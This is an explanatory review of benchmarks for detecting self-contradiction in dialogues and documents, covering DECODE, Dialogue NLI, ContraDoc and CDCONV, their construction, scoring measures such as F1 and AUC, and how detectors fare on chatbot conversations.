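# Benchmarks for detecting self-contradiction in dialogues and long documents

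## What a contradiction benchmark asks a model to do

A self-contradiction benchmark is a collection of dialogues or documents with an answer key that marks which ones contain two statements that cannot both be true. Researchers run a detector over the collection, either a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) or a smaller classifier trained for the purpose, and count how often its answers match the key. The collections differ mainly in where their contradictions come from. People wrote some on request, and chatbots produced others in conversation. Editors or language models inserted others into consistent documents, and some are mistakes that authors made and published.

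*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical dialogue in which a person asks a chatbot what it does for a living, and it says it is a stay-at-home mother. When the person asks how many children it has, it replies that it has none yet but plans to get married soon. For documents, *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) gives the example of a text in which two sentences state incompatible numbers of patients. These conflicts are easy to spot when the two statements are side by side, but harder to find within a full dialogue or document. Li and colleagues cite psychological research in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar informative text, especially when the conflicting passages were far apart.

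### What counts as a self-contradiction

A self-contradiction is a pair of statements, by the same speaker or in the same document, that cannot both be true under the same reading. Benchmark builders differ on how strictly to take "cannot". In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) rejected the strict logical standard, under which two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true, as too narrow to be useful. They instead counted sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. For example, they label it a contradiction if one sentence says that Sally sold a boat to John and another says that John sold a boat to Sally. Each could have sold the other a boat, but hardly anyone reads the pair that way.

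Other benchmarks also count conflicts that are not strictly logical. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treats two utterances as contradictory if one person would be unlikely to say both. "I'm a lawyer" therefore contradicts "I'm a doctor", and looking forward to a basketball game contradicts a dislike of sporting events, although Welleck and colleagues grant that neither pair is a strict logical inconsistency. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates flawed conversations to test language models as judges, instructs its simulated assistant to contradict itself by shifting a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" in one turn becomes "one of several factors" later. A primary factor can literally be one of several, so the conflict is in what a listener takes the later phrase to imply. A detector that looks only for strict logical conflict will miss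 items like these, and one that uses Welleck and colleagues' definition will flag a lot of text that a stricter answer key treats as consistent.

Self-contradiction and factual error are different faults, but they overlap. When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, even if the reader can't tell which. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) used this to catch false statements by ChatGPT without looking anything up. They had the model write a second sentence on the same point and checked whether it contradicted the first. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of the contradictions, and for 35.2% the researchers could neither verify nor refute the content using online text. A document can also be wrong without contradicting itself. If it gives the same wrong date ten times, it is consistent, and a contradiction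 detector should pass it.

An announced change of mind is not a self-contradiction either, because the speaker has withdrawn the earlier statement and now asserts only the later one. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for scoring long dialogues, handles changes made by the user. Suppose a user tells the assistant to replace an advertising slogan with one about relaxing, and the assistant then describes an audience that wants a calm morning. If the user's request were ignored, this description would seem to contradict what the assistant wrote about the old slogan, so the method removes such revisions before it checks for contradictions. An assistant that reverses itself without announcing the change or being told to make it has contradicted itself, even if the new answer is right.

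Self-contradiction is harder to separate from conflict between two sources, because some of the older literature deliberately counts both as contradiction. In one pair from the collection of de Marneffe and colleagues, eyewitnesses said that a man entered a London subway station by jumping the turnstile, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. They label the pair a contradiction because an analyst comparing reports would want to know about it. But a newspaper article that carried both sentences would not contradict itself, since its author asserts only that the witnesses said one thing and the documents suggest another, and both assertions are true. The distinction matters for training data. When de Marneffe and colleagues gathered 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and similar material, they concluded that real contradictions arise mainly because information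 changes over time (a rising death toll, for instance) or because different parties see an event differently, neither of which involves one author losing track of what he has written.

### From sentence pairs to whole conversations

Most early detectors came out of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first very large dataset for this task, with 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, a worker might write that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are chasing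 a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch.

The last of these contradicts the caption only if both sentences are about the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic", which conflict only if they describe the same boat. A fixed rule doesn't help, because an annotator who always assumes a single event must conclude that a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about somebody's lunch, and an annotator who never assumes it will find almost no contradictions. Tying both sentences to one photograph mostly solved the problem. At least three of five annotators agreed on the label in 98% of the pairs the researchers checked, and all five agreed in 58%. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports nearly identical agreement for text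 that describes no photograph, after some trial and error with the instructions.

Welleck and colleagues applied the method to dialogue. Their dataset, Dialogue NLI, takes its sentences from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who each played a character based on a short list of facts, called a persona. Annotators reduced each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). The researchers then automatically matched lines of conversation to these triples by shared words or close similarity, and labeled pairs of sentences by rule. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. To create contradictions, the researchers paired sentences with opposed relations (liking and disliking cooking) or incompatible values (short and tall), or changed a number, so that three sisters became four.

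The rules yielded 310,110 training pairs, but some of the labels they assigned were inaccurate. Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs afresh, and Welleck and colleagues kept a pair in their "gold" test set only if at least two of the three agreed with the automatic label. This removed a quarter of the pairs, leaving 12,376. About a third of the contradictions made by swapping a value were removed, perhaps because many of the swapped facts can be true of one person at once.

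Still, a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI scored 90% on the gold set, while the same design trained on the photo captions of Bowman and colleagues scored 47%. Always giving the most common label scores 35%. Welleck and colleagues wanted such a classifier mainly to filter a chatbot's candidate replies, and on one of their test sets it cut the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona from 32.5% to 9%. *MoCoRP* (2025), a later paper on persona-based chatbots, likewise distinguishes Dialogue NLI, which serves to make dialogue models more consistent, from DECODE, Nie and colleagues' dataset specifically for detecting contradictions.

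Dialogue NLI gives the classifier two sentences and assumes that any contradiction is between them. In a real conversation or document, nobody has selected the pair in advance. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that contradictory documents in ContraDoc, a dataset by Li and colleagues, average 38 sentences, and these are short documents. A document of that length has 703 sentence pairs, so a classifier that checked them all and wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs would raise about seven false alarms.

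The detector must also work out what each sentence refers to. Nie and colleagues tested a detector that compares a speaker's last utterance with each of that speaker's earlier ones and takes the highest contradiction score. They note that it fails when a pronoun refers to something the other speaker brought up. Suppose the chatbot in their example had answered only "none yet" when asked how many children it had. Without the question, that answer doesn't contradict the chatbot's statement "I am a stay-at-home mom".

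Whether two complete sentences contradict each other can depend on the surrounding conversation. *VISTA* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that says in one claim that its brother lives out of town and in another that he lives in the city. Only the conversation makes it clear that both claims concern the same brother. The *VISTA* method splits each turn into separate claims and checks them one at a time. When its developers added the full dialogue history to the check, the F1 score (defined below) rose by 61.2 points in one comparison, mostly because the detector found contradictions it had previously missed. Other contradictions appear only when more than two statements are considered together. A speaker who says that he has exactly two brothers, and later mentions Tom, Sam and Luke as brothers in three separate remarks, has contradicted himself across four statements, although any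 two of them are compatible. Welleck and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases.

### A verdict, evidence or a list

In the simplest format, the model answers yes or no. Nie and colleagues supply a dialogue and ask whether its last utterance contradicts anything said before. Li and colleagues supply a document and ask whether it contradicts itself anywhere, which is harder because the model has to find both conflicting statements. In either version, the model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, it may answer yes for a report that gives two different patient counts, but only because it misread a date.

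Several benchmarks therefore require evidence along with the label. Nie and colleagues ask for the numbers of the earlier utterances that the last one contradicts, and their strict score counts an answer only if the label and the evidence both match the key exactly. Li and colleagues have the model quote the conflicting sentences and check whether the planted one is among them. Tan and colleagues, who call this check an evidence hit, show that a detector can always pass it by quoting the whole document. They add evidence precision, the share of the quoted sentences that belong to the true evidence, and evidence recall, the share of the true evidence that the detector quoted. If the key lists sentences 4 and 19 and the detector returns 4, 19 and 22, it scores a hit, with evidence precision of two thirds and full evidence recall. If it returns only sentence 4, it has perfect evidence precision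 but no hit, and its evidence recall is one half.

A detector gives evidence only for documents it flags, so its success rates at flagging documents and finding evidence multiply. If it flags 80% of contradictory documents and finds the full evidence in 60% of those, it finds the full evidence in 48% of all contradictory documents.

In the third format, open search, the detector reads a text and returns a list of every contradiction it finds, which may be empty. An editor checking a report needs this kind of search. Li and colleagues test part of it. They tell the model that the document contains one self-contradiction and ask for the five most likely sentences, in order of likelihood, so the model doesn't have to decide whether there is a contradiction. Tan and colleagues come closer to open search. They ask the model whether the text contradicts itself and have it quote the evidence, then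 delete the quoted sentences and ask again until it answers no. Finally, they pool everything it quoted.

When a detector outputs a list of contradictions, there is no natural way to count true negatives, so measures that depend on that count lose their meaning. And when a listed item is missing from the answer key, either the detector is wrong or the key is incomplete, and a person has to reread the text to find out which.

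### How the scores work

Suppose a test set holds 200 dialogues, 100 contradictory and 100 consistent, and a detector answers as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Detector answers yes | Detector answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory dialogues | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) |
| Consistent dialogues | 30 (false positives, FP) | 70 (true negatives, TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts. The last column applies the measures to a detector that answers yes to every input without reading it.

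| Measure | Formula | This detector | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 150/200 = 75% | 100/200 = 50% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/110 = 73% | 100/200 = 50% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 80% | 100/100 = 100% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160/210 = 76% | 200/300 = 67% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30/100 = 30% | 100/100 = 100% |

Recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

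Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 and label an item contradictory if the score is above some threshold, often 0.5. Moving the threshold changes all four counts, so Nie and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen contradictory item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, with ties counting half. If two contradictory dialogues score 0.9 and 0.4 and two consistent ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the contradictory dialogue scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 75%. A detector that gives every item the same score has an AUC of 50%.

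A detector that reads none of the text scores a surprising 67% in the table. F1 leaves out true negatives, so false alarms lower the score only by lowering precision, and a detector that flags everything on a balanced test set still has 50% precision. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result. Let b be the base rate, the share of items that are contradictory, and suppose a detector with no information flags c items out of n. Its expected F1 is 2bc / (bn + c), which rises with c, so it scores highest by flagging all n items, with an F1 of 2b / (1 + b). At a base rate of one half, that is two thirds, while tossing a coin for each item would score only 50%. The score for flagging everything falls as contradictions become rarer.

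Li and colleagues asked models to judge whether a document contradicted itself and to quote the evidence. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, flagged nearly every document, consistent or not, and reached an F1 of 65%. OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 reached only 54% because it rarely flagged a document, although 88% of its flags were right. But when the models correctly flagged a contradictory document, GPT-4 quoted the planted sentence 92.7% of the time, compared with 14.5% for Llama 2.

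## Contradictions that people write into dialogues on request

Most of DECODE, the dataset that Nie and colleagues published in 2020, comes from crowdworkers who were paid to continue a dialogue between two people so that one of the speakers contradicted himself. Nie and colleagues wanted to detect contradictions by chatbots, but they had people write most of the examples so that the data would be less tied to the habits of particular bots. They also collected a smaller test set of real chatbot contradictions, which made it possible to check whether a detector trained on requested contradictions can find those made by chatbots.

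The detectors in these experiments are small classifiers from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are outdated. The differences between the scores are still informative because they come from how the data was made.

### How crowdworkers made the dialogues

Each worker saw the opening of a conversation from one of four existing collections, which range from small talk about oneself to discussions of Wikipedia topics. The worker then added one or two utterances, making the last one contradict something the same speaker had said earlier, and marked the earlier utterances involved as evidence. Nie and colleagues did not restrict the type of contradiction, so it could concern a fact, a feeling or a piece of advice. In one conversation about a weekend with old friends, the second speaker hopes the first will stay in touch with them. When the first remarks that friends sometimes grow apart, the second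 tells him to forget about them and go on with his life.

Before contributing, a worker had to label five test dialogues correctly, three of them contradictory. No worker could write more than 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's habits. For part of the collection, three other workers judged whether each dialogue contained a contradiction. All three confirmed the contradiction in 65.3% of cases, two did in 19.2%, and one or none did in 15.5%. The contradictory dialogues in the development and test sets are the 4,121 that all three confirmed.

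The other 13,592 of the 17,713 contradictory dialogues went into the training set without this guarantee. If the checked dialogues were typical, about one in seven of the training contradictions would not convince a majority of readers. The test set excludes every contradiction on which readers disagreed, so it is bound to be easy for readers. This affects Nie and colleagues' comparison with people, which infers a large gap between their detectors and humans from the fact that three annotators verified every test example.

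To balance the data, the researchers added an equal number of consistent dialogues from the same four collections, with the same distribution of lengths. This gave 27,184 dialogues for training, 4,026 for development and 4,216 for the main test. The consistent dialogues end with utterances from ordinary conversation, whereas the contradictory ones end with utterances that workers wrote when told to contradict. A detector can therefore do well by recognizing which utterances were written on instruction, without comparing them with anything earlier in the dialogue.

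### Two altered test sets and a set of chatbot conversations

Nie and colleagues made two more test sets by editing the contradictory dialogues in the main test. For the first, they inserted two randomly chosen utterances between the conflicting ones. In their example, one speaker sympathizes about a cigarette ash stain ("that sucks really bad") and later says that such stains are no big deal. The edited version puts an irrelevant exchange about remembering good times between the two remarks. The contradiction remains, so the correct label for all 2,079 dialogues in this set is "contradictory".

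For the second set, the researchers kept each dialogue's last utterance but deleted the earlier remarks it contradicted. In one dialogue, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting, then ends the conversation by saying that it sounds delicious. Without the first remark, the last no longer contradicts anything. The researchers also deleted a neighbouring utterance by the other speaker, so that the two still took turns. A detector should find no contradiction in any of the 2,011 dialogues in this set.

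Neither set is balanced. A detector that always gave the same answer would score 100% on one and 0% on the other, so the two scores are useful only when read together.

Crowdworkers produced the chatbot conversations by talking to a range of bots, including versions of BlenderBot, Facebook's open chatbot from 2020. Some bots composed their replies, and others picked from existing ones. Workers marked any utterance in which the bot contradicted itself, and in some conversations they were told to goad it into doing so. Three more annotators checked each label. The human-bot test has 764 dialogues, half of which end with a contradiction by the bot. The goading makes contradictions more frequent than in ordinary use, but the bots still produced the wording themselves.

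### The whole-history and pairwise detectors

Nie and colleagues made both detectors by further training a pretrained language model, in most experiments RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019. Each detector takes two pieces of text and outputs a probability that they contradict each other. The detectors differ in which texts they compare.

Let the dialogue be u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, where uₙ is the last utterance, and let f be the trained classifier. The whole-history detector joins all the earlier utterances into one text, with markers showing who is speaking, and compares it with the last utterance in one step:

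ŷ = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

The pairwise detector takes the highest probability over S, the set of earlier utterances by the last speaker:

ŷ = max { f(uᵢ, uₙ) : uᵢ ∈ S }

In either case, the detector flags the dialogue if ŷ is above 0.5.

In the conversation about old friends, the last speaker had made two earlier remarks, first that it must have been fun to catch up and then that they hoped the friends would stay in touch. Suppose the classifier gives the first remark a 0.04 probability of contradiction and the second 0.93 (the figures are invented). The pairwise detector then outputs 0.93 and flags the dialogue. It can also list as evidence every earlier utterance whose probability exceeds a set threshold, here only the second. The whole-history detector gives a single number for the whole conversation, so it can't identify which utterance was contradicted.

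However, the pairwise detector ignores what the other speaker said. It may also raise more false alarms in long conversations, because a single wrong comparison is enough to flag the dialogue.

### A lead on the main test that reverses on chatbots

Nie and colleagues trained both detectors on five collections, separately and in combination. These were DECODE, Dialogue NLI, the photo captions of Bowman and colleagues, the successor to those captions with more varied text, and the third round of Adversarial NLI, whose sentence pairs people wrote to fool existing models. The table shows the accuracy of the RoBERTa versions. Both tests are balanced, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

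| Detector | Training data | Main test | Human-bot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | All five collections | 97.46% | 77.09% |
| Whole history | DECODE only | 96.85% | 70.03% |
| Whole history | All except DECODE | 84.42% | 61.91% |
| Whole history | Dialogue NLI only | 57.19% | 60.34% |
| Pairwise | All five collections | 94.19% | 83.64% |
| Pairwise | DECODE only | 93.19% | 84.69% |
| Pairwise | All except DECODE | 86.67% | 77.36% |
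| Pairwise | Dialogue NLI only | 76.54% | 75.26% |
| Pairwise | Photo captions and their successor | 77.40% | 73.17% |

The whole-history detector trained on all the data makes fewer than half as many errors on the main test as the pairwise detector trained on DECODE, but it scores more than seven points lower on the chatbot conversations. With 764 dialogues, chance could move either score by about three points, so sampling is unlikely to explain the reversal. The reversal is larger when both detectors are trained only on DECODE, with the whole-history detector 3.7 points ahead on the main test and 14.7 points behind on the chatbot conversations.

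The detector in the last row was trained without any dialogue. It was almost 20 points behind the DECODE-trained whole-history detector on the main test, but it scored higher on chatbot conversations, 73.17% to 70.03%. A researcher who chose between the two by their main-test scores would therefore pick the less accurate one for checking chatbots.

The pretrained models BART and RoBERTa also ranked differently on the two tests. With the pairwise method and DECODE training, BART scored 94.47% on the main test, slightly better than RoBERTa, but 79.19% on the chatbot dialogues, more than five points below RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa did better there because its pretraining text was more varied, but they did not test this.

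The pairwise detector often found the right evidence as well. When trained on DECODE, it got both the label and the evidence exactly right on 80.86% of the main test, about 12 points below its accuracy on labels alone. This strict score is easier to do well on than it may seem, because the right evidence for a consistent dialogue is an empty list. A detector that always answered "no contradiction" would score 50%, and the one trained only on the caption dataset and its successor scored less, at 47.70%.

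### What detectors learn from requested contradictions

The altered tests help explain the reversal. When Nie and colleagues inserted two irrelevant utterances, the DECODE-trained whole-history detector still flagged 97.5% of the dialogues. When they instead deleted the contradicted utterances, which removed the contradiction, the detector still flagged about two thirds of the dialogues, for an accuracy of 34.4%. The pairwise detector scored 91.5% on the first test and 78.4% on the second.

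Ordinary consistent dialogues give a baseline for these false alarms. The whole-history detector was wrong on 3.15% of the main test dialogues, half of which were consistent, so it flagged at most 6.3% of the consistent ones. It flagged 65.6% of the dialogues with deleted evidence, which are also consistent but end with an utterance that a worker wrote to contradict something. The pairwise detector's rate rose much less, from at most 13.6% on the main test to 21.6% after deletion.

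Nie and colleagues conclude that the whole-history detector had overfitted to superficial patterns in the training data, and that these patterns remain after the deletion. They don't identify the patterns or report training a detector on last utterances alone, which would be the most direct check. The patterns may come from the way the dataset was built. A worker with one or two utterances to create a contradiction in may write an abrupt denial or a blunt change of opinion, as in the advice to forget one's friends, and such endings would be rarer in the conversations that supplied the consistent examples.

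Deletion may also have left some real contradictions in place. If a speaker expressed the same opinion twice and the worker marked only one instance, the other would still conflict with the last utterance, and a detector would be right to flag it. Deleting turns can also leave a conversation that doesn't flow. Either problem could explain some of the pairwise detector's false alarms, but it's hard to see how they would give the whole-history detector a false-alarm rate of two thirds on the same dialogues.

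The insertion test is less informative about the pairwise detector. Adding utterances leaves all the original comparisons in place, so the highest probability can't fall, and any dialogue flagged before the insertion is still flagged afterwards. The detector's 91.5% therefore measures how often it recognizes requested contradictions and doesn't measure how well it copes with longer conversations. The risk in longer conversations is that the detector flags consistent ones, and this set contains no long consistent dialogues.

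The whole-history detector may be weaker because its input includes too much of the other speaker's text. Nie and colleagues tested this by removing the other speaker's utterances. Accuracy on the chatbots' dialogues rose only from 70.03% to 73.17%, so most of the pairwise detector's advantage must come from comparing utterances one at a time. The pairwise detector may also benefit from its training on pairs of utterances sampled from DECODE dialogues. If some of those pairs matched an ending written on request with an earlier remark it didn't contradict, the training data would have included such endings under both labels, making their wording a less reliable guide to the correct label.

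Surface cues in DECODE don't account for the whole drop on chatbots. The whole-history detector trained only on Adversarial NLI, and so on no DECODE dialogues, still fell from 82.21% on the main test to 59.69% on the chatbots. Either chatbot contradictions are harder to recognize, or contradictions that people write on request, as they also did for Adversarial NLI, resemble each other across datasets. The test with deleted evidence supports the surface-cue explanation better, because its last utterances are the same as in the main test.

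### Checking every utterance by a chatbot

In the human-bot test, a detector judges only the last utterance of each dialogue, and half of those utterances are contradictory. Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every bot utterance in the same 764 conversations, which contain 8,933 utterances, 381 of them contradictions. The pairwise detector trained on DECODE did best, with an AUC of 87.16% and an F1 of 36.21%. It found 74.28% of the contradictions (about 280), but only 23.94% of its flags were correct, and it raised about 900 false alarms. The whole-history detector trained on the same data had an AUC of 73.40%, a precision of 17.05% and a recall of 50.13%.

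The 8,933 utterances include those of the human speakers, which the detector did not check in this test. Humans and bots took turns, so the bots probably produced about half of the utterances. That would make roughly one in twelve of the checked utterances a contradiction, rather than the one in 23 calculated from the full total.

Nie and colleagues also found that the pairwise detector flagged 5.5% of human utterances and 22.9% of bot utterances. Among bot utterances that someone had marked as contradictory, it flagged 44.3% of those where one annotator agreed with the mark, 46.3% where two did and 74.3% where all three did. Its flags thus roughly match human judgments. Its recall in the test above was also 74.3%, which implies that the test counted only unanimous cases as contradictions. Some of the 900 false alarms must then be utterances that one or two annotators considered contradictory.

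The difference between 5.5% and 22.9% is harder to interpret. Bots in 2020 contradicted themselves more than people do, and Nie and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the detector can tell good utterances from bad ones. But the detector flagged far more bot utterances than annotators called contradictory, so it may be reacting to something else in the way the bots wrote, such as vagueness or abrupt changes of subject.

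The detector's proposed use is to block a bot's inconsistent replies. Recall matters more than precision there, because a bot that discards a good reply can usually produce another. But an auditor looking for contradictions in a log has to read four flagged utterances to find one that is contradictory.

### Comparing chatbots and choosing their replies

A detector that raises many false alarms can still compare chatbots well if it raises them at a similar rate for each. For every bot with at least 180 utterances, Nie and colleagues plotted the detector's average contradiction probability against the share of utterances that people had marked as contradictory. The linear correlation was 0.81, so the detector could rank these bots fairly well. But its averages were far too high to estimate how often a bot contradicted itself. They were mostly between 0.15 and 0.5, while people mostly marked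 between 4% and 12% of a bot's utterances as contradictory. The correlation also comes from a small group of related bots.

The researchers then used the detector to re-rank BlenderBot's candidate replies, so that the bot gave the one least likely to be a contradiction. They tried this on 176 points in conversations, 76 where BlenderBot had originally contradicted itself and 100 where it had not. In one condition they generated candidates by top-k sampling, which picks each word at random from the 40 most likely. In another they used beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences and tends to produce nearly identical candidates.

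| Method | Contradictions by the detector's count | Contradictions by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |

Before re-ranking, the detector's overall contradiction rate was close to the human judges' rate. After re-ranking, the detector found almost no contradictions in the top-k replies, while people still found them in a quarter. Nie and colleagues warn that the detector's figure is too optimistic because the same detector both chose and scored the replies. Re-ranking selects contradictions that the detector can't recognize along with consistent replies. With beam search, the candidates were often rewordings of one another, so the detector had less to choose from and its count fell less.

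The published version of the paper reports results for the 76 original contradictions separately, and the benefit of re-ranking looks much larger at these points, where the bot was prone to contradict itself. With top-k sampling, the share of replies that at least two of three people called contradictory fell from 69.7% to 39.5%, and the share that the detector flagged fell from 42.1% to 2.6%.

Using the detector may have increased contradictions elsewhere. The paper also scores the 76 cases by the average share of judges who saw a contradiction, which fell from 66.2% to 39.9%. If the human figures for all 176 cases use the same average, as their decimals suggest, then the average at the other 100 points rose from about 6% to about 15%. That could happen if the detector wrongly rejected consistent replies and failed to catch contradictory ones. Nie and colleagues say only that there was little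 left to improve at those points.

Later work used DECODE to train the bots themselves. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) presents a method for teaching a language model what not to write, and uses it to train chatbots on both the contradictory and the consistent dialogues. In its best results, fewer than 4% of replies contradicted the conversation, but a trained classifier counted the contradictions. Given the gap between 1.1% and 25.6% in Nie and colleagues' test, human readers need to check such a figure before it can count as a rate of contradiction.

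### DECODE-trained detectors on later chatbots

DECODE's human-bot test covers only bots from 2020. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, retrained the pairwise detector on 16,046 DECODE examples and tested it on replies by eight other chatbots, including ChatGPT and three generations of BlenderBot. It scored 95.2% on the contradictions that people wrote on request for DECODE and 74.9% on the human-bot test. On the eight newer sets, each with 100 contradictory and 100 consistent replies, it scored between 54.0% and 65.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A detector they trained on contradictions by other chatbots did better on all eight sets.

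Sato and colleagues also compared chatbots' contradictions with those that people wrote for DECODE. Chatbots sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply, as when one said that it had been to a place before and then that the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the eight bots, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictions were of this kind, but none of 200 from DECODE were. People asked to contradict an earlier remark evidently pick one and deny it in a reply that is otherwise consistent.

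Annotators also agree less about contradictions in chatbots' replies than about those people write on request. When at least one of three annotators saw a contradiction in a chatbot's reply, the other two agreed in only 30.4% of cases. Sato and colleagues give 78.4% for DECODE, but this appears to rest on a misprint in Nie and colleagues' paper, which reports 6,214 unanimous dialogues where its percentages imply 4,121. The corrected figure is 70.7%, still more than twice as high. The lower agreement must explain some of the detector's poor scores, since Sato and colleagues counted a reply as contradictory when two of three annotators said so, while DECODE's test required all three. According to *CDCONV*, a Chinese benchmark from 2022, DECODE covers too few of the typical kinds of contradiction, and its human-written cases differ from those that users provoke in chatbots.

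The detector's performance on unselected conversations was also modest. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, ran the released DECODE detector on 1,634 replies by four chatbots in conversations with students. Its F1 for self-contradiction was 31.1%, compared with 20.7% for ChatGPT-3.5 prompted to do the same task. DECODE flagged 215 replies, about twice as many as the human annotators. But when they scored one set of human labels against the other, the F1 was only 44.3%, so no detector could have come close to 100% on this material. One of the four chatbots was a version of BlenderBot that already used DECODE to re-rank its replies, so the detector was partly checking replies it had helped to select.

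Prompted language models have since improved. *Dialogue You Can Trust* (2024), which appears to use the same conversations, found no significant difference in accuracy on self-contradiction between OpenAI's GPT-4o and human annotators. The comparison favoured the model because, when two annotators disagreed, the study counted the model's answer as correct if it matched either one.

Nobody appears to have published a DECODE score for a language model released in 2025 or 2026, though recent papers such as *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cite the dataset as earlier work. The nearest substitute is a test in *VISTA*, where GPT-5, prompted as a judge, reached an F1 of 89.1% on 500 of Sato and colleagues' dialogues, half of them contradictory. That F1 means GPT-5 made at most 61 errors, for an accuracy of at least 87.8%. The DECODE-trained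 detector's accuracy was at most 65.5% on other samples from the same collection.

A current model might well score even higher on DECODE's main test, but that alone would be weak evidence of how it handles chatbots. A model not trained specifically on DECODE would have had less opportunity to learn the workers' habits, but the dialogues and their labels have been public since 2020 and may be in its training data. The 2,011 dialogues with deleted evidence would be a more useful test, because a model that relied on the endings or remembered the original labels would report contradictions that are no longer there.

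## Contradictions that chatbots produce themselves

Contradictions by chatbots are hard to collect because the bots make few of them in ordinary conversation. *CDCONV*, the Chinese benchmark from 2022, first examined 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each. At that rate, finding the 4,351 contradictions in the finished dataset would have meant reading about 130,000 turns. *CDCONV* therefore provoked the bots into contradicting themselves, as Sato and colleagues later did in English. Provoking the bots reduces the reading needed, but the method of provocation also influences which contradictions the dataset contains.

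### How CDCONV provoked two Chinese chatbots

Each of the 11,660 conversations in *CDCONV* has two messages from a user and two replies from a bot. For most of them, the researchers took a question such as "Do you have children?" from a collection of human-written dialogues and let the bot answer. A program then produced the user's second message, and the bot replied again. The detector judges this second reply.

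The second messages imitate behaviour that had led to contradictions in the 200 conversations. The table gives the share of second replies that contain a contradiction, calculated from the dataset's published counts.

| How the program made the user's second message | EVA | PLATO |
|---|---|---|
| Sent something short and empty, such as "Emm" | 17.5% | 30.5% |
| Asked about a detail in the bot's first reply | 43.0% | 32.5% |
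| Asked about a detail in the user's first message | 47.7% | 44.7% |
| The same, mostly reworded as "Do you know…?" | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Repeated the first question in other words | 31.8% | 31.5% |
| Swapped a word for a synonym or antonym, or added a negation | 38.7% | 25.9% |

The program picked out a name, place or date from what the bot had said and generated a question with that detail as the answer. For example, when one bot, either EVA or PLATO, said, "I am also in Beijing," the program asked, "Where are you?", and the bot answered that it was in Shanghai. The program rephrased questions by translating them into English and back.

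The most productive method is also the most doubtful. In the published example, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom beautifully in autumn, and the bot agrees that they are beautiful and calls autumn its lucky season. The user then asks whether the bot knows when chrysanthemums bloom, and it says no. The bot has ignored what the user told it, but its two replies can both be true. This method supplied 1,093 of the 4,351 contradictions, about a quarter. The paper doesn't report how many of them resemble the example. A detector that looks for two incompatible statements by the bot would miss such cases, and the answer key would count those misses as errors.

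Two annotators labelled each conversation, and a third joined them to settle any disagreement. They discarded conversations with offensive or garbled messages, those in which the bot's first reply already contradicted itself, and those in which its second reply evaded the question. PLATO gave evasive replies to 22% of the unmodified questions about the user's first message. Removing these replies makes the labels cleaner, but a detector used on real conversations would have to handle them.

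### Three kinds of contradiction

The annotators sorted the contradictions into three categories. In a contradiction within a sentence, the reply conflicts with itself, as when a bot says it has no children, only a daughter. In role confusion, the bot replies as if it were the user. One bot said it was in its third year of junior high school and asked, "and you?" The user answered only "Emm", and the bot answered its own question, saying it was older and in its third year of senior high. In a history contradiction, the reply conflicts with the earlier conversation, as in the Beijing and Shanghai example above.

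Each reply has one label, and the annotators checked the categories in the order given here. A reply that contradicts both itself and an earlier reply therefore counts only as a contradiction within a sentence.

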